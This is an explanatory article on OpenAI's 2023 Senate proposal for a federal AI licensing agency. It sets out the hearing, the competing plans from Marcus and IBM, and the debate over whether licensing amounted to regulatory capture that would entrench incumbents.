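# OpenAI's 2023 call for a federal AI licensing agency and the accusation of regulatory capture

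## What do licensing and regulatory capture mean, and why did both come up in 2023?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a United States Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, so that a developer would need the government's permission to build or release one. Critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to benefit the regulated industry, or its leading firms, rather than the public. OpenAI was then an incumbent, or established market leader, and incumbents can often afford a licence more easily than newcomers can.

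### The spring of 2023

Altman testified in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed its request that all AI laboratories stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Cory Booker said at the May hearing that nobody would pause, because there was no institution that could make them.

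On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to the White House's (2023) attendance list. They discussed transparency, testing AI systems and protecting those systems from attackers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). President Biden stopped by briefly and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed" to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. He was being polite, but he was also right that the companies had the expertise. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) calls it "a dangerous dynamic" when legislators rely on the industry to learn about its risks.

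Several senators at the hearing regretted how Congress had handled social media, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Senator Richard Durbin recalled that the government had wanted to give a new industry breathing space. He was not sure he was happy with the outcome, which in his account included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media, and Chris Coons said that it could not afford to be as late with AI.

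Durbin also could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Lawmakers did not want to act too late again, and a leading company was offering them a way to act early. Pillsbury, a law firm that wrote up the hearing, named three Democratic senators and one Republican who supported a federal AI agency there. The offer also raised suspicions of capture because a leading company was making it.

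### From a promise to a licence

Licensing is one of several regulatory tools. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares four that lawmakers have proposed for AI: disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing. The table lists these between voluntary promises, which are weaker, and lawsuits, which are a separate mechanism.

| Tool | What it involves | Everyday example | Who can stop the product |
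|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The firm makes a promise | A food company promises to put less salt in its soup | Only the company |
| Disclosure | The firm must inform the public | The nutrition label on the tin | Shoppers, by leaving it on the shelf |
| Registration | The firm must notify the government | A maker of tongue depressors lists them with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nobody before the sale, once the firm has filed |
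| Independent audit | An outsider checks the firm or its product | An outside accountant examines a listed company's books | Not the auditor, who can only report; others may act on the report |
| Licence | The firm must wait for permission | The FDA reviews the trials of a vaccine before anyone may sell it | The agency, by refusing permission or withdrawing it |
| Liability in court | The firm pays for harm it has caused | Someone who falls from a faulty ladder sues its maker | Nobody before the sale; a court rules after the harm |

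In May 2023, many of the commitments AI developers had made to the government were voluntary. For instance, KOIN reported that at the time of the White House meeting, leading developers agreed, without any legal duty to do so, to let outsiders test their systems in public that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

Blumenthal suggested something like nutrition labels for AI. Altman called it a great idea, as did Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and frequent critic of the industry, who testified beside him. But a label helps only people who can act on it. The standard American example of successful disclosure is the information companies must give investors, though Guha and colleagues note a sceptical view that the credit may belong to the analysts who translate the filings and the shareholders who sue over false ones. Registration requires somebody to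 check the filings. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal rules on reporting results, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Audits need an agreed standard. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI used in hiring, then twice delayed enforcing it amid requests to clarify what the audits had to contain.

The names of these tools don't reliably show how strict they are. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs costs against benefits before approving one, so registration works as a licence. For firms that cannot afford to comply, a disclosure duty can also work as a licensing requirement or a ban. An AI bill's place in the table depends on who can refuse approval and at what point, not on its title.

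Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI licensing to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a permit from a commission that governs how it is done. He wanted an AI agency that could both grant and revoke licences. Proposals differ on what should need a licence. Most would require one before a developer releases a model. Some would also require one for development, on the grounds that thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or that its developer could use it privately without ever releasing it.

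The FDA already licenses AI in one field, medical devices, and had approved 950 devices that use it by August 2024. But a medical device has a known purpose, and a regulator can test it for that purpose, much as crash tests imitate common road accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer keeps changing it. A federal AI licensing agency would have to decide what to test for and how large an update must be to require a new application.

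Senator Josh Hawley preferred the courts and asked why not just let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley answered that the threat of it is powerful on its own. That threat may well make a developer hold back a risky product, but it does not let anyone outside the company examine the product before the public uses it.

### Thresholds and preemption

Altman proposed licensing only some AI models, so a law based on his proposal would have to specify which ones. A compute threshold does this by the amount of calculation used to train a model. It gives regulators a standard measure, but that measure is only a proxy for what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from smaller models, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

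A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. This is closer to the actual worry but harder to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure such dangers, and people can make a model more capable after its release with further training, better prompts or added software. Either kind of threshold also determines which firms bear the burden of regulation, so the choice matters as much to the argument about capture as to the one about safety.

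Preemption is the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. It came up at the 2023 hearing in connection with privacy, for which Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted a national law. Marcus raised the same problem for AI, saying that if Missouri and California set different rules, companies might have to train separate models at great expense. Either a strict or a weak federal law would spare them that expense, so a company's request for preemption is hard to interpret without knowing what would replace the state laws. By 2026, preemption of state AI laws had become White House policy. The Hoover Institution describes a March 2026 framework that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard, and a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary testing and explicitly stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

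### Two meanings of capture

Li (2023) observes in *Regulatory capture's third face of power* that, in casual use, "regulatory capture" covers any regulation that benefits the industry rather than the public. The term is used for two rather different complaints.

In one sense, regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Hawley was describing this when he said that agencies usually end up under the control of the people they are supposed to be watching. It can happen without bribery. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, covers "revolving doors", through which staff move between the regulator and the industry, as well as lobbying through information and pressure. Blumenthal's concern about expertise also fits this sense. He said the companies would run circles around a new agency that had no scientists of its own.

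The other complaint is about rules that firms want because the rules will hurt their rivals more. Economists have a well-developed theory of this. Marcus warned of it at the same hearing, describing a regulatory burden so heavy that only the big players could bear it. In the 2000s, for example, the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for regulation by the FDA, and Wallach writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that it is easy to see the motive as a wish for an environment hostile to upstart competitors.

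The two complaints imply opposite behavior. A company that expects to control the agency should want it to be lenient, and some scholars now use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules weakened or prevented. A company that wants to shut out rivals should welcome strict rules, provided it can meet them. Critics who don't specify which kind of capture they mean can therefore treat almost anything a company does as proof.

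Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book that Wallach reviews, give a strict definition of regulatory capture, which requires that regulation be repeatedly directed away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They concede that probably no case meets this definition without controversy. Their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, calls the weakness of the evidence an open secret in their field.

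An incumbent may gain from a rule without having been the reason for it, and some famous cases of capture have looked weaker on closer examination. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers said established stations had kept competitors off the air. Moss and a co-author reviewed the record and found that broadcasters were divided and that some were among the strongest supporters of expansion. Much of the opposition came from engineers who feared interference, manufacturers who feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs who did not want to lose their frequencies.

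### Intent and effect

The definition of capture that Carpenter and Moss use includes a motive, but much of the worry about AI licensing does not depend on one. A rule causes entrenchment when it makes it harder for new or smaller firms to challenge the leading ones, whatever anyone intended. Stanford HAI warns that a licensing scheme could most burden those with the fewest resources and leave market power with a handful of rich companies, and this could happen without bad faith. Even mild duties can have some of this effect. When a presidential order told federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, small agencies struggled more than large ones, though nobody had designed the order to favour large agencies.

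A sincere licensing proposal can therefore entrench incumbents, while a cynical one can fail to. For example, a company might propose licensing in order to burden its rivals, only for Congress to set the threshold so high that only the company's own models need a licence. Motives can also be mixed. According to an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, demand for regulation often begins with a real public concern, which special interests then use for their own ends.

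A company's motive shows, if at all, in its conduct, especially in what it does when a rule would work against its interests. A rule's effect depends on its text, including its threshold and exemptions, and on how much compliance costs. Legislators can change that effect without determining the company's motive. American securities law, for example, requires less disclosure from smaller companies than from large ones.

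## What exactly did Altman ask Congress for?

Altman and OpenAI described the proposal several times between May and July 2023, and the versions differ. The best-known version, a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, comes from his spoken answers at a hearing on 16 May. His written testimony for the same hearing was milder.

### The written request

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) is mostly about OpenAI's structure, products and testing, with the requests to the government near the end. Altman wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should test them before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. He also wanted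 a broad range of experts and organizations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date, and he asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work worldwide. He did not name a new or existing agency in this testimony.

Because of that "or", Congress could have given Altman what he had asked for in writing by passing only a registration law, which would not have given any official the power to stop a model.

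In his opening statement at the hearing, Altman said that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements". The earlier version had said "should" instead of "might" and had listed registration instead of testing. In both versions, the rules would apply to developing a model as well as releasing it, so the government could intervene before the model existed.

### How the agency came in

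Marcus was the first witness to call for a new agency. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he tells Durbin that the United States probably needs a "Cabinet-level organization" for AI because there are so many risks and the field moves so fast. Altman supported him, but focused on the international side. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent. He also argued that the United States had the leverage to set standards for other countries because few companies can supply the specialized chips needed to train a leading model.

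After comparing AI to nuclear power, Graham then asked Altman about a domestic agency and whether AI tools should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency, and he agreed that it should be able to withdraw a licence, even when Graham said this could put a company out of business. So Marcus and Graham suggested the agency that people associate with Altman before he did, but he readily accepted the idea and soon began proposing it himself.

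That happened when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could get everyone killed. Altman gave the clearest answer of the three witnesses:

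1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away and would make sure that developers met safety standards.
2. Those standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
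3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit the model and report whether it met the standards, including its scores on particular questions.

The three parts depend on one another. Without the licence, a developer could release a model that had failed a test. The tests would give the agency firmer evidence than a general sense that a model was safe, and with the auditors, it would not have to rely on figures from the company it was judging. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and that OpenAI would be happy to recommend other people.

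Kennedy also asked in writing for the specific tests that a model has to pass before release, after Altman had promised Kennedy's office a long list of them at the hearing. Altman's reply, *Questions for the Record* (2023), is dated 22 June and contains no such list. He attached OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and how the company had handled them, and wrote that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as how often a model should refuse in a given category of risk. At other times staff asked whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. Models that looked much more capable than earlier ones went to a safety board, and small updates got a lighter review.

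That may be a sensible way for a company to decide about its own products, but an agency that refuses a licence has to be able to defend its reason in court, and it would struggle to do so by arguing that somebody's understanding had not converged. The second part of the plan therefore depended on tests that were not yet developed enough to be used in a law. Altman more or less conceded this when he described standardized tests for dangerous capabilities as an active area of research at OpenAI and its competitors.

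### Which models would need a licence

Senator Jon Ossoff said any law would need a section defining what it covered, and told Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change over time. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind, Altman first offered to follow up later. Ossoff pressed him, and he named the ability to change what people do or believe through persuasion or manipulation, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

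The biological example is fairly easy to defend because it describes a rare and serious danger that most software comes nowhere near. The persuasion example is much harder to reconcile with what else Altman said that day. When Senator Mazie Hirono told him she could not picture a licensing scheme for a technology this vast, he answered that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. For the models of 2023, he suggested lighter rules, such as labels on AI-generated images, and Hirono noted that Congress did not need a licensing scheme for that.

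But Altman had already told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the following year. Marcus had added that the danger was already here, and cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If the ability to influence beliefs is enough to require a licence, GPT-4 may have needed one already. A workable threshold would have to specify how persuasive a model must be, and compared with what. Altman was thinking aloud at a senator's request, so treating his two examples as a draft law would be unfair, but they were the only capabilities he offered as thresholds.

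Because current models would have been exempt, a licence requirement would also have placed little burden on OpenAI in the short run. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

Hawley had asked Altman whether he would support a six-month pause in AI development. Altman said that the important things were instead audits, red teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass "before training". Regulators cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so before training they would have to examine the developer instead, looking at things such as its security, its plans for the new model and the test results of its last one. But Altman had described tests before deployment when he spoke to Kennedy. The two sets of checks could be separate stages of one licence, but he did not present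 them that way.

### Who would carry the burden

Senator Peter Welch, who had concluded that Congress needed an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman named two dangers. An agency might slow American companies so much that China or another country overtook them. It might also impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus, speaking next, called that kind of outcome regulatory capture. Altman said that to avoid this, the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and build on, should have room to work.

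Altman still wanted smaller developers to follow some rules. "We still need them to comply with things," he said, because somebody can do great harm with a smaller model. He never specified what these things were, though the burden on smaller developers depends on them. Having to report serious accidents would cost a startup very little, but having to run the same dangerous-capability tests as OpenAI could cost it a great deal, even if it never needed a licence.

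Booker was more worried about the largest companies, and found it "terrifying" how few of them had so much control over people's lives. Altman agreed that only a small number of firms would have the resources to train the leading models. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since there would be fewer companies to watch closely. This is a reasonable point about enforcement, because an agency can inspect five laboratories more thoroughly than five hundred, but it also gives the regulator a reason to be comfortable with a concentrated market. Altman's remedy was wide access to OpenAI's models, so that other businesses could cheaply build their own products on them, as he said many already were. Booker was still doubtful at the end of the hearing, and asked how a technology controlled by so few companies could spread opportunity.

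### What Marcus and IBM wanted instead

The third witness was Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells AI to businesses. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), argues for what the company calls "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. In June, she expanded on her position in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), as Marcus did on his in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). The table compares the three plans, using the witnesses' spoken and written answers.

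| | Altman | Marcus | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strictest rules | What a model can do, or the compute behind it | How many people a product will reach | What a company uses the AI for, such as deciding on loans or jobs |
| Who enforces them | A new licensing agency | A new national agency, working towards a global one | Existing agencies with expertise in each field |
| What happens before release | Tests for dangerous capabilities, then an independent audit | Outside experts review the developer's case that the product is safe | Companies assess the impact of high-risk uses and test for bias |
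| What small developers must do | Something lighter, which he did not specify | Simple registration for small research releases | Whatever the use requires, regardless of the developer's size |
| Who pays for harm | A new framework divides responsibility among developers, businesses and users | A new framework makes companies answer for indirect harms too | Courts mostly apply existing law |

Marcus said at the hearing that he fully agreed with Altman's answer to Welch, but their proposals differed on which systems would need approval. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's for any product that a company planned to release to 100 million people. The company could first test it on a million or even ten million users and fix any problems it found. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Under his plan, a popular chatbot could need a review even if it was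 no more capable than GPT-4, while Altman's licence would begin with models that nobody had built yet.

Marcus's version has its own weakness, because a company does not always know how many users a product will attract, and a model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon. He also used "licensing" to mean something closer to registration than to a permit. He wanted every generative AI system on the market to have a license and watermarks so that people could trace a harm to the system that caused it.

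Montgomery wrote that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for those two products depend mainly on how people use them, not on the wrench. She argued that it would likewise be "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its uses. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." Asked about licences, she said that some tools might need them. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could see no need for an agency to deal with perhaps "the most transformative technology" ever.

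Later, after Booker listed the federal agencies that regulate cars, she conceded that one could imagine a need for something similar in AI. In her written answers of 5 June, she again favoured enforcement by existing agencies. She also asked for federal preemption of state laws and no right for private individuals to sue under the new rules, neither of which Altman had requested. IBM's position on licences hardened afterwards. By April 2025 an IBM official was arguing against any licensing regime for AI, saying it would raise costs and disadvantage smaller players, according to the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2025).

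Senators raised two objections to IBM's approach. Hirono observed that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its developer cannot sort it into one category of use. Coons argued that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. But use-based rules could have protected people in 2023 from systems that already influenced credit and employment decisions, whereas Altman's licence would not have applied to those systems.

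Each company's plan also suited its existing business and would not have disrupted it that summer, though that does not make either plan wrong. IBM wanted the rules for protecting the public to fall on whoever deploys an AI system that deals with individuals, and IBM seldom deploys such systems. OpenAI wanted the licensing threshold set somewhere above its current products.

### The clarifications of May, June and July

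Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on OpenAI's blog. They defined superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for such systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect it, require audits, test it against safety standards and restrict how widely the developer deployed it. Companies could first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law.

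The founders also considered slowing progress. Governments could merge the leading projects into one, or the developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, with a new organization backing the agreement. The authority would focus on threats to human existence and let each country decide what an AI may say.

OpenAI's founders wrote that companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The news site Quartz noted that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold and so escape the regulation Altman had proposed to Congress. It was also unclear whether the founders' threshold was the same as the one in Altman's proposal. A licence requirement that starts somewhere on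 the way to AGI could take effect years before one that starts with superintelligence.

OpenAI gave the most detailed version of its proposal on 12 June to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported licences for future "foundation models", general models that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer might need a licence to create one that was "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe".

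This is a moving threshold, and a lower one than superintelligence. If officials had accepted GPT-4 as safe, only developers who expected to surpass it would need a licence. Once a stronger model had passed its tests, the threshold would rise to that model's level without Congress having to revise a number.

But it would require a developer to predict a model's abilities before training it, and somebody would have to rule on which earlier models had been safe. GPT-4 also owed part of its safety to OpenAI's training, filters and monitoring of users. Another developer could build an equally capable model without these safeguards and it would still fall below the line, a problem OpenAI did not discuss.

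OpenAI added two ideas that Altman had not raised in May. Developers might have to register large training runs with officials in advance. The government might also license the companies that supply computing power, which OpenAI thought could be "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". It did not explain how, but presumably a supplier would have to check a customer's licence before renting out its machines. Such a rule could have reached Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's own computing. OpenAI also called the amount of computing behind its models a promising basis for extra duties on developers like itself, although Altman had told Ossoff that he preferred to base them on capability.

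In his answers of 22 June, Altman repeated much of this almost word for word. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them to the licences governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt the best available security. He went further on liability than he had in May, saying that a court should consider whether the developer had set clear rules of use and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had broken or evaded them.

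He mentioned neither a new agency nor compulsory independent audits, the first and third parts of his answer to Kennedy, although Durbin had asked which specific regulations he supported. Leaving them out of a written answer doesn't mean he had withdrawn them, and companies tend to be more careful on paper. But his written answers supported licences without saying who would issue them.

On 20 July Bloomberg reported on an internal OpenAI document, drafted after the White House meeting of 4 May, that set out policy commitments. According to Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023), the company supported the idea of requiring a government licence to develop advanced AI. The document also suggested that OpenAI was willing to reveal more about the data it used to train its image generators.

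The memo is weak evidence that OpenAI held the same position in private as in public, because a list of policy commitments reads like something written for officials to see.

### What the proposal left undefined

Altman acknowledged in June that many questions remained open, including how to define the models that would need a licence and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unduly. The gaps were wider than those two:

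- Where the threshold lies. Altman never gave an amount of compute or a measurable level of ability, and OpenAI described at least three different lines in six weeks.
- When a developer must hold the licence. It could be before training, before release, or at both points.
- Whether the licence belongs to the company or to the model. If an agency revoked it over one dangerous system, the company might or might not be able to go on selling its older ones.
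- What counts as passing. OpenAI had no fixed set of tests and pass marks that an agency could adopt.
- Who audits. OpenAI told the NTIA that it was still unclear how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, and what standards they should apply. It did not suggest who would pay them.
- Who issues the licence. Altman backed a new agency when he spoke and named none when he wrote. He proposed no budget or staff for it.
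- What startups and open-source projects would still have to do.
- How to revoke a licence for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI ran its strongest models as an online service and could switch them off, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.
- How the rules would bind developers abroad. Altman pointed to American control over chips, without explaining what would happen if another country refused to take part.
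- Whether a federal licence would displace state laws. IBM asked for preemption in June 2023, and Altman took no position on it at the hearing or in his written answers.

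## Who called it regulatory capture, and what would show them right?

Talk of capture began at the hearing, among people who had mostly agreed with Altman. Marcus warned of a burden that only the big players could bear. He also warned that Congress might "make it appear as if we are doing something" while nothing really happened, which he compared to greenwashing. Other critics later split roughly along these lines, with some expecting a licence to keep smaller competitors out and others expecting it to be a formality. Both could be right if the paperwork were expensive but did not improve safety.

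Hawley expected the industry to capture any agency, and wanted a new federal right to sue instead. Anyone harmed by generative AI could sue its developer, alone or in a class action. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI, and said clearer laws would definitely be a good thing. Hawley's plan would avoid one kind of capture, because the industry would have no single agency to win over. But Congress would have to write a law creating the right, and companies can lobby over the definition of harm as easily as over a licence.

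Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal, the chairman, contrasted that day's witnesses, including Altman, with industries that tell Congress they are in favour of rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he called the witnesses' willingness "genuine and authentic". He still worried about the effect of what they were asking for, and had warned a little earlier that rules can help big companies get bigger and shut out competitors.

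Some journalists thought the senators had been too trusting. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the host Brooke Gladstone said Kennedy's question about whether Altman could administer the rules was like asking a fox to guard the henhouse. Her guest, Will Oremus, wondered whether it is still regulatory capture if the senators "just hand you the keys". It may not be under a strict definition, which requires the industry to bring about the capture itself.

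### Critics who alleged a motive

The simplest accusation, that Altman wanted to shut out rivals, appeared on the day of the hearing. Rowe (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony*, reported that critics saw the proposal as a ploy to stop competitors from growing strong enough to displace OpenAI, with Altman "pulling the ladder up behind himself". The image fits in one respect, since OpenAI had trained and released GPT-4 without needing anyone's permission.

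Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, make the argument at more length in an essay for Econlib. They start with OpenAI's 2019 change from a non-profit to a capped-profit company. OpenAI needed huge sums for chips, staff and training, and investors expect a return on such sums. A company can earn that return by constantly improving its product or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. They write that the cost of building a model already makes the market hard to enter, and that regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible".

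They object to profits from a legal barrier, which they think destroy value, but not to OpenAI's success itself. In their view, its early research and its partnership with Apple create value, even though both also strengthen its position. This distinction is sensible and makes their complaint more precise than a general dislike of large companies.

But Crombie and Nicastro infer Altman's motive from what OpenAI stood to gain. Every leading firm has an incentive to welcome barriers against its rivals, so the incentive alone doesn't show which firms act on it. They add that Altman met senators privately, dined with House members and spoke vaguely about AI going "quite wrong". An executive seriously worried about AI might well have done the same. The vagueness is their better point, because someone who wants a law against a particular danger should be able to describe it, and Altman named capabilities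 only after some pressing.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered a theory in which some supporters of AI regulation are sincere. His June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), has a section on "the Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", a comparison he explained again on a podcast that July (Fortune, 2023). Baptists wanted America to ban alcohol because they believed drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they expected to get rich by selling alcohol illegally. Similarly, people who honestly fear AI may help pass rules that enrich people who don't. Andreessen wanted big AI companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they could, but not to achieve regulatory capture or form a cartel under government protection.

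His comparison explains how a coalition can form without a conspiracy. It doesn't help much in judging one person, because an executive can believe AI is dangerous and also profit from regulating it. Nor does it show whether the Baptists are right about the danger. If advanced AI is as dangerous as they fear, somebody profiting from a safety rule is a reason to design the rule carefully, but only a weak reason to reject it.

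Two prominent researchers made the charge in October 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. LeCun's employer gave away the weights of its models, and Andreessen's firm invested in startups, so both had commercial reasons to oppose licences. Discrediting Altman solely for having an interest in the outcome would therefore mean discrediting some of his accusers too.

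### Critics who predicted harm whatever the motive

Other critics objected to the effects of regulation and made no claim about what Altman wanted. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. In a tweet that The Verge quoted, he compared requiring a licence to train a model to requiring one to write code, and said it would further concentrate power and slow progress, fairness and transparency. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, told the same publication that regulation "invariably favours incumbents".

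Delangue's comparison is persuasive for small models, which a student can train for a class. It is less persuasive for frontier models, which very few organizations can afford to train and which were the ones Altman said he wanted to license. Delangue may have feared that officials would lower the licensing threshold over time, which is a reasonable concern about any threshold they can change, though he didn't say so explicitly. Mostaque's "invariably" is too strong, since a rule can be written to apply only to incumbents.

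In the week of the hearing, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which warned of "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". It mostly argued that licences would impose large compliance costs, hinder competition and let China close the gap with the United States. Altman had named the last two dangers himself, so he and the group disagreed less about whether they existed than about whether Congress could avoid them.

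Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was worried about enforcement. He argued in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that the government would need "Orwellian" levels of surveillance to stop people from training frontier models without a permit, and that countries such as China probably wouldn't follow the same rules. The amount of surveillance needed depends on which models require a permit. Watching a few enormous data centres is much easier than watching every laptop, but a threshold low enough to catch small models would require something closer to what Thierer feared.

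The critic with the most direct experience was Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Wheeler calls a licence "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". He describes how this happened in broadcasting, but does not argue that Altman secretly wanted it to happen in AI.

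Broadcast licences were supposed to prevent signal interference and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop those conditions, while the licence holders kept their exclusive rights. The rights made them rich, and they used the resulting political power to protect the rights. On this account a licensing scheme can begin honestly and be captured later, so even if Altman was sincere in 2023, that would not rule out capture.

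A broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody, because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, but an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler himself notes that AI models are not scarce in the way the airwaves are, but he concludes that unlicensed use will follow. Because capable open models are free to download, he expects "pirate AI", like the unlicensed radio station that the FCC once traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

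This creates some tension in Wheeler's case, because a licence for the largest developers does not protect them from much competition if unlicensed models remain cheap, widespread and good enough for most purposes. The licence might still win them the most profitable customers, who would prefer a government-approved supplier. His more convincing complaint is that a rule for a handful of companies would not address most harmful uses of AI. He still calls Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", because he wants behavioural standards for all AI providers and a new federal agency to enforce them, without the licence.

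### Critics who expected an empty exercise

Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission. She told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Companies would say they had a licence and knew what the harms were, then carry on as before without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". Delangue and Mostaque had the opposite worry, that a licence would be too hard to get.

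West also said companies "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about artificial general intelligence, while people are already suffering from the systems in use. The Verge pointed out that facial recognition's mistakes with Black faces had led to wrongful arrests, yet nobody at the hearing discussed AI surveillance. The European Union's draft AI Act would have banned some existing uses, such as predictive policing, but the licence Altman proposed would not have addressed predictive policing or facial recognition.

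Her other criticisms were about who gets treated as the expert on AI. She told the New York Times it was ironic that the people voicing concern about harm were rapidly releasing the systems responsible for it, a remark reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The Senate Is Getting a Crash Course on How to Regulate AI*. In the institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI*, she is quoted calling the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp a "convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. The idea may still be partly true, as several senators admitted, but Congress can hire its own experts.

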